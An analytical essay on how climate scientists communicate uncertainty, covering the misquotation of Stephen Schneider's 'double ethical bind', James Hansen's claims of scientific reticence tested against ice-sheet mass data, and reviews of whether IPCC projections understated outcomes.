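| 3. They want a better world, which here means less risk of disastrous climatic change | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
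| 4. "To do that we need to get some broadbased support" | Kept | Opens with "Scientists should consider stretching the truth" | Includes the same invented words |
| 5. Support requires "loads of media coverage" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 6. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios" and hardly mention doubts | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 7. No formula can solve this "double ethical bind" | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
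| 8. Each scientist must decide on the right balance between effective and honest | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 9. "I hope that means being both" | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Schneider's opening sentences set out two obligations, and the middle ones trace what the wish to help would lead a scientist to do, given how the media work. Sentence 6 is the conclusion of that reasoning. Without the first sentence's promise to include every doubt, there is no competing obligation, and the passage reads as a plan instead of a dilemma.

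Dropping the last line changes the meaning of the eighth sentence most. On its own, that sentence reads as an invitation for each scientist to choose how much honesty to give up. With the last line, Schneider is saying he hopes nobody will give up any. The *Detroit News* version also cut the motive in the third sentence, so "To do that" no longer refers to reducing a danger and seems to describe a scientist who only wants publicity.

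Even with the last line, the words "So we have to" in sentence 6 may be read as a report of what television demands or as an instruction. Schneider later told Bunting (2003), in *No grey areas in a green's world*, that he had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. His 1988 editorial supports him, because there he wrote soberly that promoting concern usually meant offering few caveats "at least, if you want media coverage". But readers of *Discover* could not have been expected to know the editorial.

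Many people have read the whole passage and still dislike it. Several said so in the comments on ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009), whose author had written to Schneider and concluded that he was attacking the culture of the sound bite. The sharpest exchange was in the comments on John Q's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. One commenter, who testified in court as a forensic scientist, objected that hoping to be honest isn't good enough, and that Schneider should have said that scientists feel these temptations and must resist them. Another replied that anyone who reads sentence 6 as a command must also read sentence 1 as a command to include all the doubts.

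That reply is a good defence of Schneider's meaning, but the forensic scientist was right about his wording. "We must" would have taken no more space than "I hope", and his opponents would have had much less to quote and would have had to make up more.

### How the misquotation spread

Simon's article offered a bet that any trend in human material welfare would improve. He wrote that some forecasts of doom were "knowingly exaggerated or false" and cited the quotation as evidence. Schneider was an old opponent of his. When Simon made a similar offer in 1995, Schneider and Paul Ehrlich, a biologist involved in the nuclear-winter debate, named 15 environmental trends they would bet on getting worse. Simon declined, saying that he didn't bet on physical conditions such as the ozone layer.

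That November Simon and Schneider debated on Australian television. Simon used part of the quotation, and Schneider told him he was taking it out of context. Four months later Simon's article appeared in *APS News* with the invented sentence. After the issue had gone to press, Simon told the editor that the sentence was wrong. Schneider (1996) published his correction in August, printing the whole passage with Simon's additions in brackets, and complained that Simon still defended the shortened version. The invented sentence may have been a careless paraphrase that ended up inside the quotation marks by mistake. Simon's continued use of the shortened version is harder to excuse, since Schneider had already explained the context to him in person.

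By then the quotation was spreading without Simon's help. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg used a shortened version and gave the full one in a footnote. John Q guesses that *The Economist* took it from Lomborg and that the politician Dick Taverne took it from *The Economist* for an article in the *Guardian*. Later in 2005 the sociologist Frank Furedi, using a version with the same cuts as Taverne's, wrote in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Schneider had "justified the distortion of evidence". The route John Q proposes is partly conjecture, but the identical cuts are good evidence of copying.

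According to a comparison published by DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate misinformation, Schnare and Riches cited Schneider's own correction as their source in the 2014 brief. They removed the brackets he had put around words to disown them and printed those words as his. They also left out his last line, from the same paragraph. Hasty reading could explain the mistake with the brackets, but not the missing line.

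John Q points out that these critics did what they accused Schneider of recommending. They thought he was a danger to the public, and to be effective they made a simplified, dramatic statement and left out the caveats.

### Schneider's remedies

Schneider had told Schell how scientists could escape the bind, but the people who quoted him left this out. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, as the dice were supposed to. He also wanted scientists to write at several lengths, from newspaper opinion pieces to articles and books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the doubts. He asked them to separate the odds from the choice of what to do, and to say whether a probability comes from measured frequencies or from judgement.

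The history of the quotation gives little support to writing at several lengths. The full passage was in print, first in *Discover* and then in *APS News*, yet hardly any of the people who repeated the short version looked it up. Lomborg gave the full passage in a footnote, but others repeated the version in his main text. A detailed book protects a scientist from the charge of concealment and helps a journalist who has time to read it, but it does little for the 50 million people watching the twenty-second news item.

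Keeping the odds separate from the policy has worked better. In his 1989 testimony Schneider called a warming of several degrees within 50 years a "better-than-even bet", and put the odds of rapid and possibly catastrophic change "in the first decimal place", meaning at least 10 per cent. These were expert judgements, and readers can check the first in 2039. He then said that he personally favoured action as insurance against catastrophic losses, but that this was a value judgement and the cost of overreacting was a legitimate concern. A senator could therefore accept his odds and still reject his policy. He slipped only in his summing-up, where he mixed a moral judgement into a statement about forecasting by saying that people were "insulting the environment" faster than they could predict the consequences.

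He kept to the practice for the rest of his life. Shortly before he died in 2010, he told a sceptical audience on Australian television that he would not take "10% risks" with the planet's life-support system, and said that this was his personal view. Curry's *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* reprints the exchange and credits him with improving how scientists communicate uncertainty, work that the IPCC formally adopted in its third assessment report.

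### Is there really a bind?

Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticizes the IPCC, thinks the bind exists only for scientists who want to influence policy, because a researcher who tells a reporter about a new finding has no cause to promote and so nothing to balance. She has a point about the editorial, in which Schneider derives half of the bind from the wish to advance one's "world view". But short broadcasts put pressure on every scientist who speaks to reporters. Hansen's 99 per cent figure was a finding about temperature records, and reporters still attached it to a different claim.

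Curry also suggests that sceptics organised partly in response to the tactics of Schneider and Hansen. The *Discover* interview can't have provoked the first wave of attacks, because Singer and Michaels had published theirs months earlier. Singer and Michaels may have been reacting to the coverage of the drought, much of which Schneider disliked too.

Chris Russill, a communication scholar whose paper Curry quotes at length, criticizes Schneider from nearly the opposite position. He sympathizes with precaution, which means acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved it, and thinks the double ethical bind serves it poorly. If a drought makes the public care, people learn to wait for visible damage before acting, which is the habit a precautionary policy is supposed to replace. Most people also hear about such events through the news, and they may blame them on God or natural variation.

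Russill's other objection is to the comparison with dice. He accepts Schneider's argument that uncertainty gives no reason to wait, since the outcome could be worse than expected as easily as better. But dice have a known number of faces, and enough throws will reveal the odds. Much of the uncertainty about climate is different, because researchers don't fully know how the parts of the system affect one another and have to use their judgement. People who learn to think of climate as dice may expect proof that nobody can provide in advance, which benefits sceptics. Schneider recognised the difference in later work and recommended statistical methods for handling expert judgement. Russill replies that this gives experts more authority over questions that ordinary citizens should help to decide, and he calls Schneider's advice a coping strategy.

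The point about the dice is a good one. The table above shows that an onlooker would have to wait twenty years to be 95 per cent certain about Washington's summers. The charge of elitism is weaker. Experts who label their probabilities as judgements and let others decide what to do give citizens more to argue with than experts who offer only a recommendation. Schneider would probably have agreed with the point about coping, since he had said from the start that he had no formula.

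More basically, honesty and effectiveness may not conflict at all. In 1988 Schneider used "effective" to mean influencing the public, but in 1996 he explained it as presenting all the plausible threats, and being honest as covering all the caveats. By the 1996 definitions, both require completeness, and they conflict only when there is too little time for both. But a speaker can be honest without covering every caveat, because leaving out minor ones misleads nobody if the one that matters is included.

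Twenty seconds also allows about 50 words at an ordinary 150 words a minute. A scientist asked about the heat in July 1988 could have said: "Heat waves like this one should come more often as the planet warms. Nobody can say that the warming caused this one, any more than one throw of a die can show that it is loaded." That takes about fifteen seconds, although a television editor might still have kept only the first half. Experimenters have since tried to measure whether including the second half would have made the scientist less persuasive. Lamb and Lane (2016), in *Aristotle on the Ethics of Communicating Climate Change*, complain that research on what makes climate communication effective tends to neglect its ethics.

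The hope of being both honest and effective also rules out very little. Bunting reports Schneider's complaint that groups like Greenpeace "very often grab the worst case" and that some greens "want to scare the hell out of you". In the same article Doug Parr, the chief scientist of Greenpeace UK, defends the use of Frankenstein imagery against genetically modified crops. He says that nobody can ask people to read 50 pages of research, and that a campaigner who uses allegory is "communicating truthfully but also effectively". Parr had arrived independently at Schneider's pairing of honesty and effectiveness, in defence of the sort of image Schneider objected to. Schneider's demand for the odds does separate the dice metaphor from the Frankenstein imagery, because the dice show an audience how often to expect a hot summer, while Frankenstein's monster gives no probability.

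## James Hansen on scientific reticence, 2007–2026

By 2007 James Hansen had decided that scientists' own habits led them to say too little, whereas Schneider had feared that the news would push them into saying too much. In 2006 Hansen had given evidence in a lawsuit that car manufacturers brought against California's limits on vehicle emissions. He said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse-gas emissions kept growing, and conceded that he was not a glaciologist, a specialist in ice. The manufacturers' lawyer challenged him to "name one" glaciologist who agreed with him publicly.

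Hansen could not think of one on the spot. This dismayed him, because he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in his conversations and e-mails with scientists who studied them. He wrote his paper on reticence to explain the gap.

Hansen's claim that scientists privately expect worse outcomes than they state publicly needs different evidence from his claim that their published estimates are too low. Either could be true without the other, since scientists might hide fears that prove mistaken or sincerely publish figures that prove too low. The courtroom story supports only the first claim, and only weakly, because scientists can be deeply concerned about an outcome they do not consider likely. A glaciologist might, for example, be very worried by a one-in-five chance of a metre of sea-level rise.

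### Why scientists hold back

Hansen thought the scientific method was partly responsible for scientists' reticence. Success in science depends on scepticism, and journals more readily accept a paper that makes cautious claims and includes many caveats. He also cited the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1961 described how scientists resist discoveries for cultural reasons. Research on how people value delayed rewards suggested another cause. A scientist who raises a false alarm is soon embarrassed, while the harm from a missed warning may not appear for decades.

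Hansen's main example was John Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University who argued in *Nature* in 1978 that warming from fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet. Ball gives Mercer's figure as a sea level rise of more than 5 metres within 50 years. Hansen noticed that scientists who called the paper alarmist gained a reputation for authority, although it was not obvious who was right. He named this the "John Mercer effect".

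Mercer was right about how the ice could be lost. Floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them, so ice on land flows faster when the shelves disappear. In 2002 the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed, and the glaciers behind it sped up. But the 50 years he gave end in 2028, and West Antarctica raised sea level by less than 7 millimetres between 1992 and 2020. The critics had good reason to doubt the date, but anyone who also rejected the mechanism made a worse mistake.

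Hansen also believed that cautious scientists found it easier to get research money. A 1981 *Science* paper by Hansen and his colleagues projected the effects of burning fossil fuels. In *Scientific Reticence*, Hansen (2017) recalls that the US Department of Energy then cited published criticism of the paper when it broke a promise to continue his group's grant of $230,000 a year. Michael MacCracken, one of the critics, had no general dislike of alarming results, since he was also estimating severe cooling from nuclear smoke in 1983.

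Another critic, S. I. Rasool, suspected the opposite incentive. He wrote in 1983 that some scientists felt compelled to stress the worst case to get the attention of the officials who controlled funding. Neither man had more than anecdotes, and one lost grant can't show how funding usually influences scientists. The 1981 paper predicted that the 1980s would probably be the warmest decade on record and that warming would stand out from natural variation in the 1990s, and both things happened.

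### Why slow ice makes delay costly

Hansen argued that by the time measurements prove an ice sheet is collapsing, people may no longer be able to prevent much of the resulting sea level rise. Ice sheets respond slowly to warming and are hard to stop once they begin to shrink. Most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap goes into the ocean, where it thins the ice shelves from below. Melting darkens an ice sheet's surface, so it absorbs more sunlight, and most of the meltwater drains to the base, where it helps the ice slide. As the ice thins, its surface sinks into warmer air. The ocean would go on warming long after greenhouse gases stopped increasing, and replacing power stations and vehicles takes decades.

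In 2007 the Earth was absorbing 0.5 to 1 watt per square metre more heat than it lost. Hansen calculated that if all this heat went into ice, it would melt enough to raise the sea by a metre every decade. His arithmetic is correct. At 0.75 watts per square metre, the Earth gains about 1.2 × 10^23 joules in a decade, enough to melt some 360,000 billion tonnes of ice, and every 360 billion tonnes raises the sea by a millimetre. In practice only about a hundredth of the heat goes into ice. The calculation shows that a shortage of heat would not prevent a rise of several metres, but it is not evidence that such a rise will happen.

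Hansen also cited evidence from about 14,000 years ago, when the sea rose roughly 20 metres in 400 years, or a metre every 20 years. Much of that water came from ice sheets over North America and Europe that no longer exist, so the episode is an uncertain guide to ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica.

Hansen wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to hear the evidence on sea level and quickly publish a report in plain language, as it had done earlier for global warming in general. He did not ask the IPCC to change.

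### One centimetre, doubled eight times

In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century, leaving out rapid changes in ice flow. Hansen thought these precise numbers would reassure people, and he gave an example of what they omitted. If the ice sheets add 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015, and each later decade adds twice as much as the one before, the total reaches 5.11 metres by 2095. About half of that rise comes in the last ten years, and only 7 centimetres in the first three decades.

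The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time of ice loss | Rise from ice sheets, 2015–25 | Total from ice sheets, 2005–95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0 cm | 5.1 m |
| 20 years | 1.4 cm | 0.5 m |
| 40 years | 1.2 cm | 0.2 m |
| No growth | 1.0 cm | 0.09 m |

Hansen admitted that he could not prove his ten-year figure, but in *Business As Usual Will Cause Catastrophic Sea Level Rise* (2007), a version of the article for *New Scientist*, he bet "$1000 to a doughnut" that it was a far better estimate than steady growth. Both articles called a sea level rise of several metres on the timescale of a century a "near certainty" if emissions kept growing.

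Scientists can now check the second step with satellites. *Mass balance of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets* (Otosaka, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 estimates from measurements of the ice's height, flow and gravitational pull.

| Period | Greenland's loss, billion tonnes a year | Antarctica's loss, billion tonnes a year | Rise in sea level, mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–96 | 35 | 70 | 0.3 |
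| 1997–2001 | 48 | 19 | 0.2 |
| 2002–06 | 180 | 62 | 0.7 |
| 2007–11 | 280 | 130 | 1.1 |
| 2012–16 | 213 | 150 | 1.0 |
| 2017–20 | 257 | 115 | 1.0 |

By these figures the ice sheets added 1.0 centimetre to sea level from 2005 to 2014, exactly as Hansen assumed. His doubling time was also reasonable when he chose it, since the annual loss had roughly quadrupled between the early 1990s and 2007–11, faster than he assumed in his example.

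Then the growth stopped. The ice sheets added about 0.6 centimetres to sea level in the six years from 2015 to 2020. To reach 2 centimetres by the end of 2024, they would have had to lose some 1,250 billion tonnes of ice a year, more than three times the 2015–2020 rate. Instead, Antarctica gained about 695 billion tonnes between July 2021 and April 2023, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multiyear Tropical Warm Pool Warming Temporarily Slows Antarctic Mass Loss, Study Finds* (2026). If Antarctica had no net gain or loss over those last four years and Greenland kept losing ice at its usual rate, the total for the second decade is about 0.9 centimetres. The 2002–2025 average in NASA's *GRACE and GRACE-FO polar ice mass loss* is somewhat higher, at 1.2 centimetres a decade. Both figures are well below 2 centimetres, so Hansen is losing his bet so far.

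The mismatch rules out a ten-year doubling that began in 2005. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because weather changes have hidden some of the loss. In *Antarctica Ice Mass Loss Since 2002 From Satellite Time Variable Gravity Missions*, Velicogna finds negligible acceleration in ice loss from either Greenland or Antarctica through 2025. She attributes Greenland's slowdown to a run of colder summers and Antarctica's pause to heavier snowfall.

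ICCI's *Unusually High Snowfall Drives Recent Stabilization in Net Antarctic Ice Mass* (2026), a summary by a network of ice researchers, reports that Antarctica lost nearly 100 billion tonnes more ice a year in 2020–24 than in 2003–19, not counting the extra snow. Greenland's glaciers carried 491 billion tonnes of ice to the sea in the year to August 2025, 7 per cent more than the 1991–2020 average of 458 billion, according to *Greenland Ice Sheet* by Poinar, Box and colleagues (2025). That increase is in the direction Hansen expected but far short of a doubling.

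If the ten-year doubling began in 2025 instead of 2015, the total by 2095 would still be dangerous, at about 2.6 metres. But nobody has observed such a doubling over the past 15 years, and Hansen's "near certainty" depended on a doubling that had only just begun. His confidence was the most overstated of the four parts of his warning. The measurements don't show whether glaciologists were hiding their fears in 2007.

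### The case against speaking sooner

Ball reported that some climate scientists were uncomfortable with what they saw as Hansen's impatience with scientific caution. Ball thought the plain-language panel was a strange idea because it would have scientists collect their thoughts and then "speak out unscientifically", without caveats. This criticism is unfair to the published paper, which calls for both plain language and "appropriate caveats".

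Ball's better argument was about the risk of being wrong in public: Hansen "could just as easily have been wrong" about the warming of the 1980s. That goes too far, because Hansen had well-understood physics as well as the temperature record to support the claim. Still, turning out to be right doesn't prove that a scientist's evidence was strong enough at the time. Ball also granted that excessive caution could lead scientists to raise the alarm too late.

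Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author of the IPCC's 2007 report, told *Science* that many people wanted the authors to extrapolate the recent losses from the ice sheets, but "we dug our heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer. If Alley meant what he said, the authors had no higher private estimate to conceal. The public took the remaining numbers for a complete estimate.

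Soon afterwards, glaciologists found that a Greenland glacier had slowed after speeding up, and some took this as support for the IPCC. Hansen replied that this was like citing a cold snap as evidence against global warming, and that the gravity satellites gave a proper perspective because they measure the mass of a whole ice sheet. He was right about the glacier. But the satellites he preferred have now shown no acceleration in ice loss over two decades, which is a more serious problem for his argument.

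Hansen's best evidence of what scientists privately believed was older and concerned a different question. At a climate conference in 1989, a participant told *Science* that in a secret ballot most people there would say the greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another complained that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is reticence in Hansen's sense, but "probably there" is weaker than the "high degree of confidence" he had expressed to the Senate, so such a ballot would not have fully supported him.

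### "Highly dangerous" becomes "could be dangerous"

In the summer of 2015 Hansen and 16 co-authors released a draft of a long paper on melting ice for public discussion. Its title called global warming of 2 °C, the limit governments had adopted, "highly dangerous". In the final version, *Ice melt, sea level rise and superstorms*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2016) wrote that 2 °C "could be dangerous".

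The paper proposed that melting ice speeds up its own melting. Fresh water from the ice is lighter than salt water, so it forms a layer on the polar oceans that traps heat below. This heat melts the ice shelves from underneath, which releases more fresh water. The layer also slows the sinking of cold water that drives the ocean's circulation. Hansen's group concluded from simulations, present-day measurements and the geological past that continued growth in emissions could raise the sea by several metres in 50 to 150 years. About 120,000 years ago, the sea stood 6 to 9 metres higher than it does now, although the world was about as warm.

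In *Dangerous Scientific Reticence*, Hansen (2016) gives his side of a dispute over a paper title that called 2 °C of warming "highly dangerous". One referee asked for "potentially dangerous", and another said the 1992 climate treaty had given "dangerous" a precise meaning. Hansen answered that the treaty uses the word once and never defines it. He compared 2 °C of warming to a dark street with a record of muggings, which a sensible person would call dangerous without being certain of an attack. The editor advised him to leave this comparison out of his formal reply because the paper was for scientists, not the public. Hansen offered to drop "highly", but the journal insisted on "could be dangerous". He accepted because he feared more delay and wanted the paper for a lawsuit that he and 21 young people had brought against the US government.

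Hansen complained, with some justification, that anyone could conclude that 2 °C "could be dangerous" with little or no research. An earlier paper of his had met a different objection at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where a member of the editorial board called "dangerous" a value judgement. That is partly true, since the word implies a view about how much risk is acceptable, but "could be dangerous" contains the same value judgement. The change to the title, which is all that most people read, only lowered the stated confidence. The website ThinkProgress noted that the wording of American cigarette warnings had instead become more definite.

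Hansen repeated to the magazine Undark that he had disagreed with the change. He also accused his field of "self-censorship" in its warnings to the public. His own motives were mixed. He acknowledged that the paper was written partly for the public, and he had recruited eminent co-authors to give it weight.

### The 2017 essay and its doubts

A year later the editor who had handled the paper told Hansen that other scientists were not citing it much. Hansen had heard that at least one leading science reporter ignored it because five of the six experts the reporter asked had advised against covering it. These private opinions were less alarmed than Hansen's public ones, whereas in 2007 he had described scientists as more alarmed in private than in public.

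Some of the hostility was about how the paper was presented. Reviewers disliked the word "superstorms" in the title, and some scientists objected to publicity before peer review was complete, as Sagan's critics had. Hansen answered that people should be free to discuss a paper labelled as a draft for discussion. A newspaper had also written of "flying boulders", although the paper said only that storm waves had carried boulders up a cliff in the Bahamas.

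The most important objection concerned the paper's rates of melting, which one author who cited it dismissed as unrealistically large. Hansen retorted that this author obviously hadn't read the paper. The rates started from measured losses, but their growth, with doubling times of 10, 20 or 40 years, was an assumption, so the measurements answer only half of the objection.

In his 2017 essay, Hansen expected the sea ice around Antarctica, which had shrunk in 2016, to recover over the next few years as more fresh water reached the ocean. He thought that more sea ice would reduce snowfall on the continent and so increase its ice loss. Sea ice has instead stayed low, and ICCI's summary links its retreat to the heavier snowfall that has offset the loss. Hansen correctly connected sea ice to snowfall but predicted the wrong direction of change.

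Hansen was more cautious in his claims about reticence than in his claims about sea ice. He thought the critics of his 1981 and 1988 papers had each looked at only part of the evidence, like blindfolded men feeling an elephant. But he wrote that the experts who rejected the newer paper were probably considering the full range of information, and that he was "not convinced" reticence was the whole story. This concession matters because a theory that attributes every disagreement to timidity could never be shown to be wrong.

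### Is global warming speeding up?

From 2023 Hansen extended the charge of understatement from ice to temperature. In *Global warming in the pipeline*, he and his colleagues estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. They argued that sulphur pollution had been hiding part of the warming by reflecting sunlight. As countries cleaned up their air, warming would accelerate from 0.18 °C a decade in 1970–2010 to at least 0.27 °C a decade. They expected total warming to pass 1.5 °C in the 2020s and 2 °C before 2050. In the subtitle of a follow-up article in 2025, Hansen and his colleagues asked whether the United Nations and the public were well informed.

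Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied in 2023 that the Earth was warming at a steady rate, as standard models had predicted, and that Hansen's group had not met the high standard of proof needed to overturn those models. Zeke Hausfather, another climate scientist, thought warming probably was accelerating, but by about as much as the models had predicted.

In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues looked for a recent surge in the temperature records and detected none. Their test could detect only an increase of at least 55 per cent in the rate of warming. Hansen's figures imply an increase of 50 per cent, so the test could have missed the surge he described even if it was real. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf then removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and reported a statistically significant acceleration.

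Hansen therefore looks closer to right than Mann about the rate of warming, but his climate sensitivity figure of 4.8 °C remains much more doubtful. Cleaner air alone can speed up warming, even if the climate is no more sensitive. In his 2017 essay, Hansen put the sensitivity close to 3 °C and used that figure to explain why his 1988 model had warmed too fast. He raised his estimate after reinterpreting evidence from the ice ages. Mann and the others disagreed with him openly and gave reasons. They were not hiding private agreement, so the first meaning of reticence doesn't apply to them.

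David Spratt, an Australian climate researcher, is more concerned with the second meaning. He and Ian Dunlop, a former coal-industry executive, argued in *What Lies Beneath* (2018) that the IPCC's search for consensus leads it to play down the extreme outcomes that should matter most to anyone managing a risk. Spratt returned to the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. His complaint is mainly about which outcomes are emphasized, so it could hold even if every central estimate were accurate. A coastal city planner needs to know both that sea level could rise five metres and how unlikely that is. Hansen's 2007 example would have been more useful with a probability attached to the ten-year doubling.

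## Have climate scientists understated? The record of past projections

Hansen's claim that published estimates of climate change are too low can be tested by comparing old projections with what happened next. One projection that proves too low is weak evidence, because even unbiased forecasters sometimes guess too low. If a panel's central estimates are unbiased, about half the outcomes should be worse than projected. Five independent outcomes would then all be worse only once in 32 times, so a run like that would be good evidence that the panel understates.

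The figure of 1 in 32 assumes that the critic chose the five variables before seeing any results. If a fair panel projects 20 independent quantities, a critic who searches the results afterwards has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least five that turned out worse than projected, and the same chance of finding at least five that turned out milder. Climate variables are also often not independent. Melting ice raises sea level, so an error about ice causes an error about sea level.

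### Sea level and the direction of new findings

The best-known comparison is *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007), which compared measurements with the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in Potsdam, Germany, led the study, and Hansen was one of its seven authors. The IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The world had also warmed by 0.33 °C in 16 years, which was in the upper part of the projected range.

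The temperature finding soon weakened. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)*, a few cooler years lowered the trend from 0.22 °C a decade to between 0.17 and 0.19 °C, near the centre of the IPCC's projections. Rahmstorf's group had not overreached, because they had named natural variation as the first candidate explanation for the faster warming. Sixteen years is too short a period to show much about the temperature trend. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2016), in *The “Pause” in Global Warming*, calculated that the world warmed at 0.31 °C a decade over the 15 years centred on 1999 but at only 0.11 °C a decade over the 15 years centred on 2005.

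The sea-level finding lasted longer. Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave repeated the comparison in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012). Temperature was following the IPCC's best estimates, but satellites measured the sea rising at 3.2 millimetres a year, against a best estimate of 2. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated* (2012), Rahmstorf concluded that the IPCC was "far from being alarmist".

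The measured rate had a margin of error of 0.5 millimetres, as dana1981 (2013) notes in *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama*, a post on the website Skeptical Science, so measurement error seemed too small to explain the gap. In 2015, however, Christopher Watson and colleagues found that the early satellite readings had drifted, and lowered the estimated rise since 1993 to between 2.6 and 2.9 millimetres a year. By those figures the sea was still rising faster than the IPCC's best estimate, but by 30 to 45 per cent rather than 60 per cent.

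Newspapers then made the understatement worse. Stefan Rahmstorf (2007), in *The IPCC sea level numbers*, described articles that presented the IPCC's lower projection of sea level rise this century, 59 centimetres instead of 88, as good news. But the new figure left out rapid changes in ice flow.

William Freudenburg and Violetta Muselli tried a different test in 2010. They reasoned that if the scientific consensus is fair, new findings should be as likely to make climate change look milder as worse. They collected reports of new findings from four American newspapers that had a record of presenting climate science as disputed. The findings were more than 20 times as likely to suggest that the consensus understated the problem as to suggest that the consensus exaggerated it.

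Choosing unfriendly newspapers was a clever precaution against political bias, but reporters of any politics prefer bad news, and few editors would print a story about a glacier melting as expected. New findings also don't establish the eventual outcome, and they can fade as quickly as the high temperature trend of 2007 did. A ratio of 20 to 1 is too large to ignore, but some of it probably reflects which findings newspapers choose to report.

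### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues collected such comparisons in 2013 and looked for a cause. They cite two large reviews from 2009. In one, a committee of the US National Research Council judged that the IPCC might have been too conservative about emissions, temperature and sea level. The other, the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a survey by 26 climate scientists, found that summer Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than in any model the IPCC assessed in 2007. It also found that the upper ocean had taken up 50 per cent more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations suggested. Frozen soils hold some 1,670 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and the IPCC had not counted any of the carbon that might escape as they thaw.

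Brysse and colleagues count some of this evidence twice. They describe the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* as "an independent analysis by a different group" from Rahmstorf's, although they admit that the data overlap. But Rahmstorf was one of its authors, and so was Richard Somerville, who had also worked on the 2007 comparison. The committee's conclusion about temperature has also held up poorly, since within a few years scientists were asking why warming had slowed.

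Brysse and colleagues concede that some predictions overstated the change. They cite Roger Pielke Jr., who found in 2008 that the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had projected more warming and a larger rise in sea level than occurred. The next two reports projected too little sea level rise and got temperature about right. The 1990 temperature projections held up through 2011, however, according to a study that dana1981 (2012) summarises in *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming*. The IPCC's 2007 statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those made in 2010 by a group of ten experts with varied opinions.

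They then examine two cases in detail. The first is NASA's 1992 warning of an Arctic ozone hole that did not appear that spring. Because the warning was an over-prediction, it is evidence for understatement only through its effect on scientists afterwards. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in a 2009 interview that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle". He suggested that for many IPCC projections the scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that every report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought that industry's attacks on Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter attributing warming to human activity, had made later authors more careful.

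Shanklin's remark is better evidence of private pessimism than Hansen's courtroom story, because it is about numbers and not just worry. But it is one man's impression, and he didn't say whose guesses he meant.

The second case is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose disintegration could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers had seen parts of it changing much faster than the models simulated. Brysse and colleagues describe four options the IPCC had. It could have used the models and attached warnings, tried several rough methods and shown all the results, or presented its total as a probable lower bound. Instead it calculated the parts it understood, assumed that ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate, and published the range that worried Hansen, with a caveat.

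Several of the authors said in interviews that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues find it equally plausible that the choice was too cautious, though they admit that only later evidence can settle the question. Calling the figures a lower bound would not have changed them, but it would have made it much harder for newspapers to report that the danger had shrunk. Later measurements are mixed. The ice sheets' losses grew until about 2010, so assuming a steady rate was a mistake. But the growth then stopped, and the estimates of up to two metres of sea-level rise that individual scientists published soon after the 2007 report require an acceleration that nobody has yet seen.

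### Why scientists might lean towards the mild answer

Freudenburg and Muselli attributed the understatement to outside pressure, since critics attack alarming claims far more often than mild ones. Brysse and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation but doubt that it is the main part, because the IPCC draws on scientists from many countries and the pattern is older than the recent attacks. They also say they know of no comparable pressure from environmentalists on scientists who were not dramatic enough. David Spratt and Ian Dunlop's 2018 attack on the IPCC shows that this is no longer true.

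Brysse and colleagues put more weight on the restraint that scientists expect of one another. A frightening prediction stirs up feelings that scientists distrust, and whoever makes it risks losing colleagues' respect. They suspect that women are penalized more than men for sounding emotional, but leave that question for others to study.

To separate these habits from politics, they turn to the argument in the 1980s over whether a giant meteorite killed the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet many geologists resisted the idea. Their field had associated sudden catastrophes with miracles and biblical floods since the nineteenth century. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that a colleague faced with such a theory would recommend the "principle of minimum astonishment". The example is a good one, but the meteorite debate is famous because the dramatic theory won. The same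 scepticism rightly led scientists to reject Immanuel Velikovsky's claim in 1950 that Venus had passed close to the Earth in historical times.

Another of their explanations is statistical. Researchers usually want to be 95 per cent confident before they announce an effect, so they are more likely to miss a real effect than to announce a false one. This can explain why they are slow to say that something has begun, such as an increase in strong hurricanes, but not why a central estimate is low, because a scientist's best guess about sea level rise doesn't depend on the standard of proof.

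Brysse and colleagues also think that accepted figures, such as the 3 °C of warming expected from doubled carbon dioxide, pull later estimates towards them. In 2005 David Stainforth and colleagues ran a large set of simplified climate models and found a nearly 5 per cent chance that the true figure is above 8 °C. Brysse and colleagues complain that the IPCC did little with this result in 2007. The neglect looks more reasonable now, since in 2021 the IPCC combined several kinds of evidence and judged that the figure is very likely between 2 and 5 °C.

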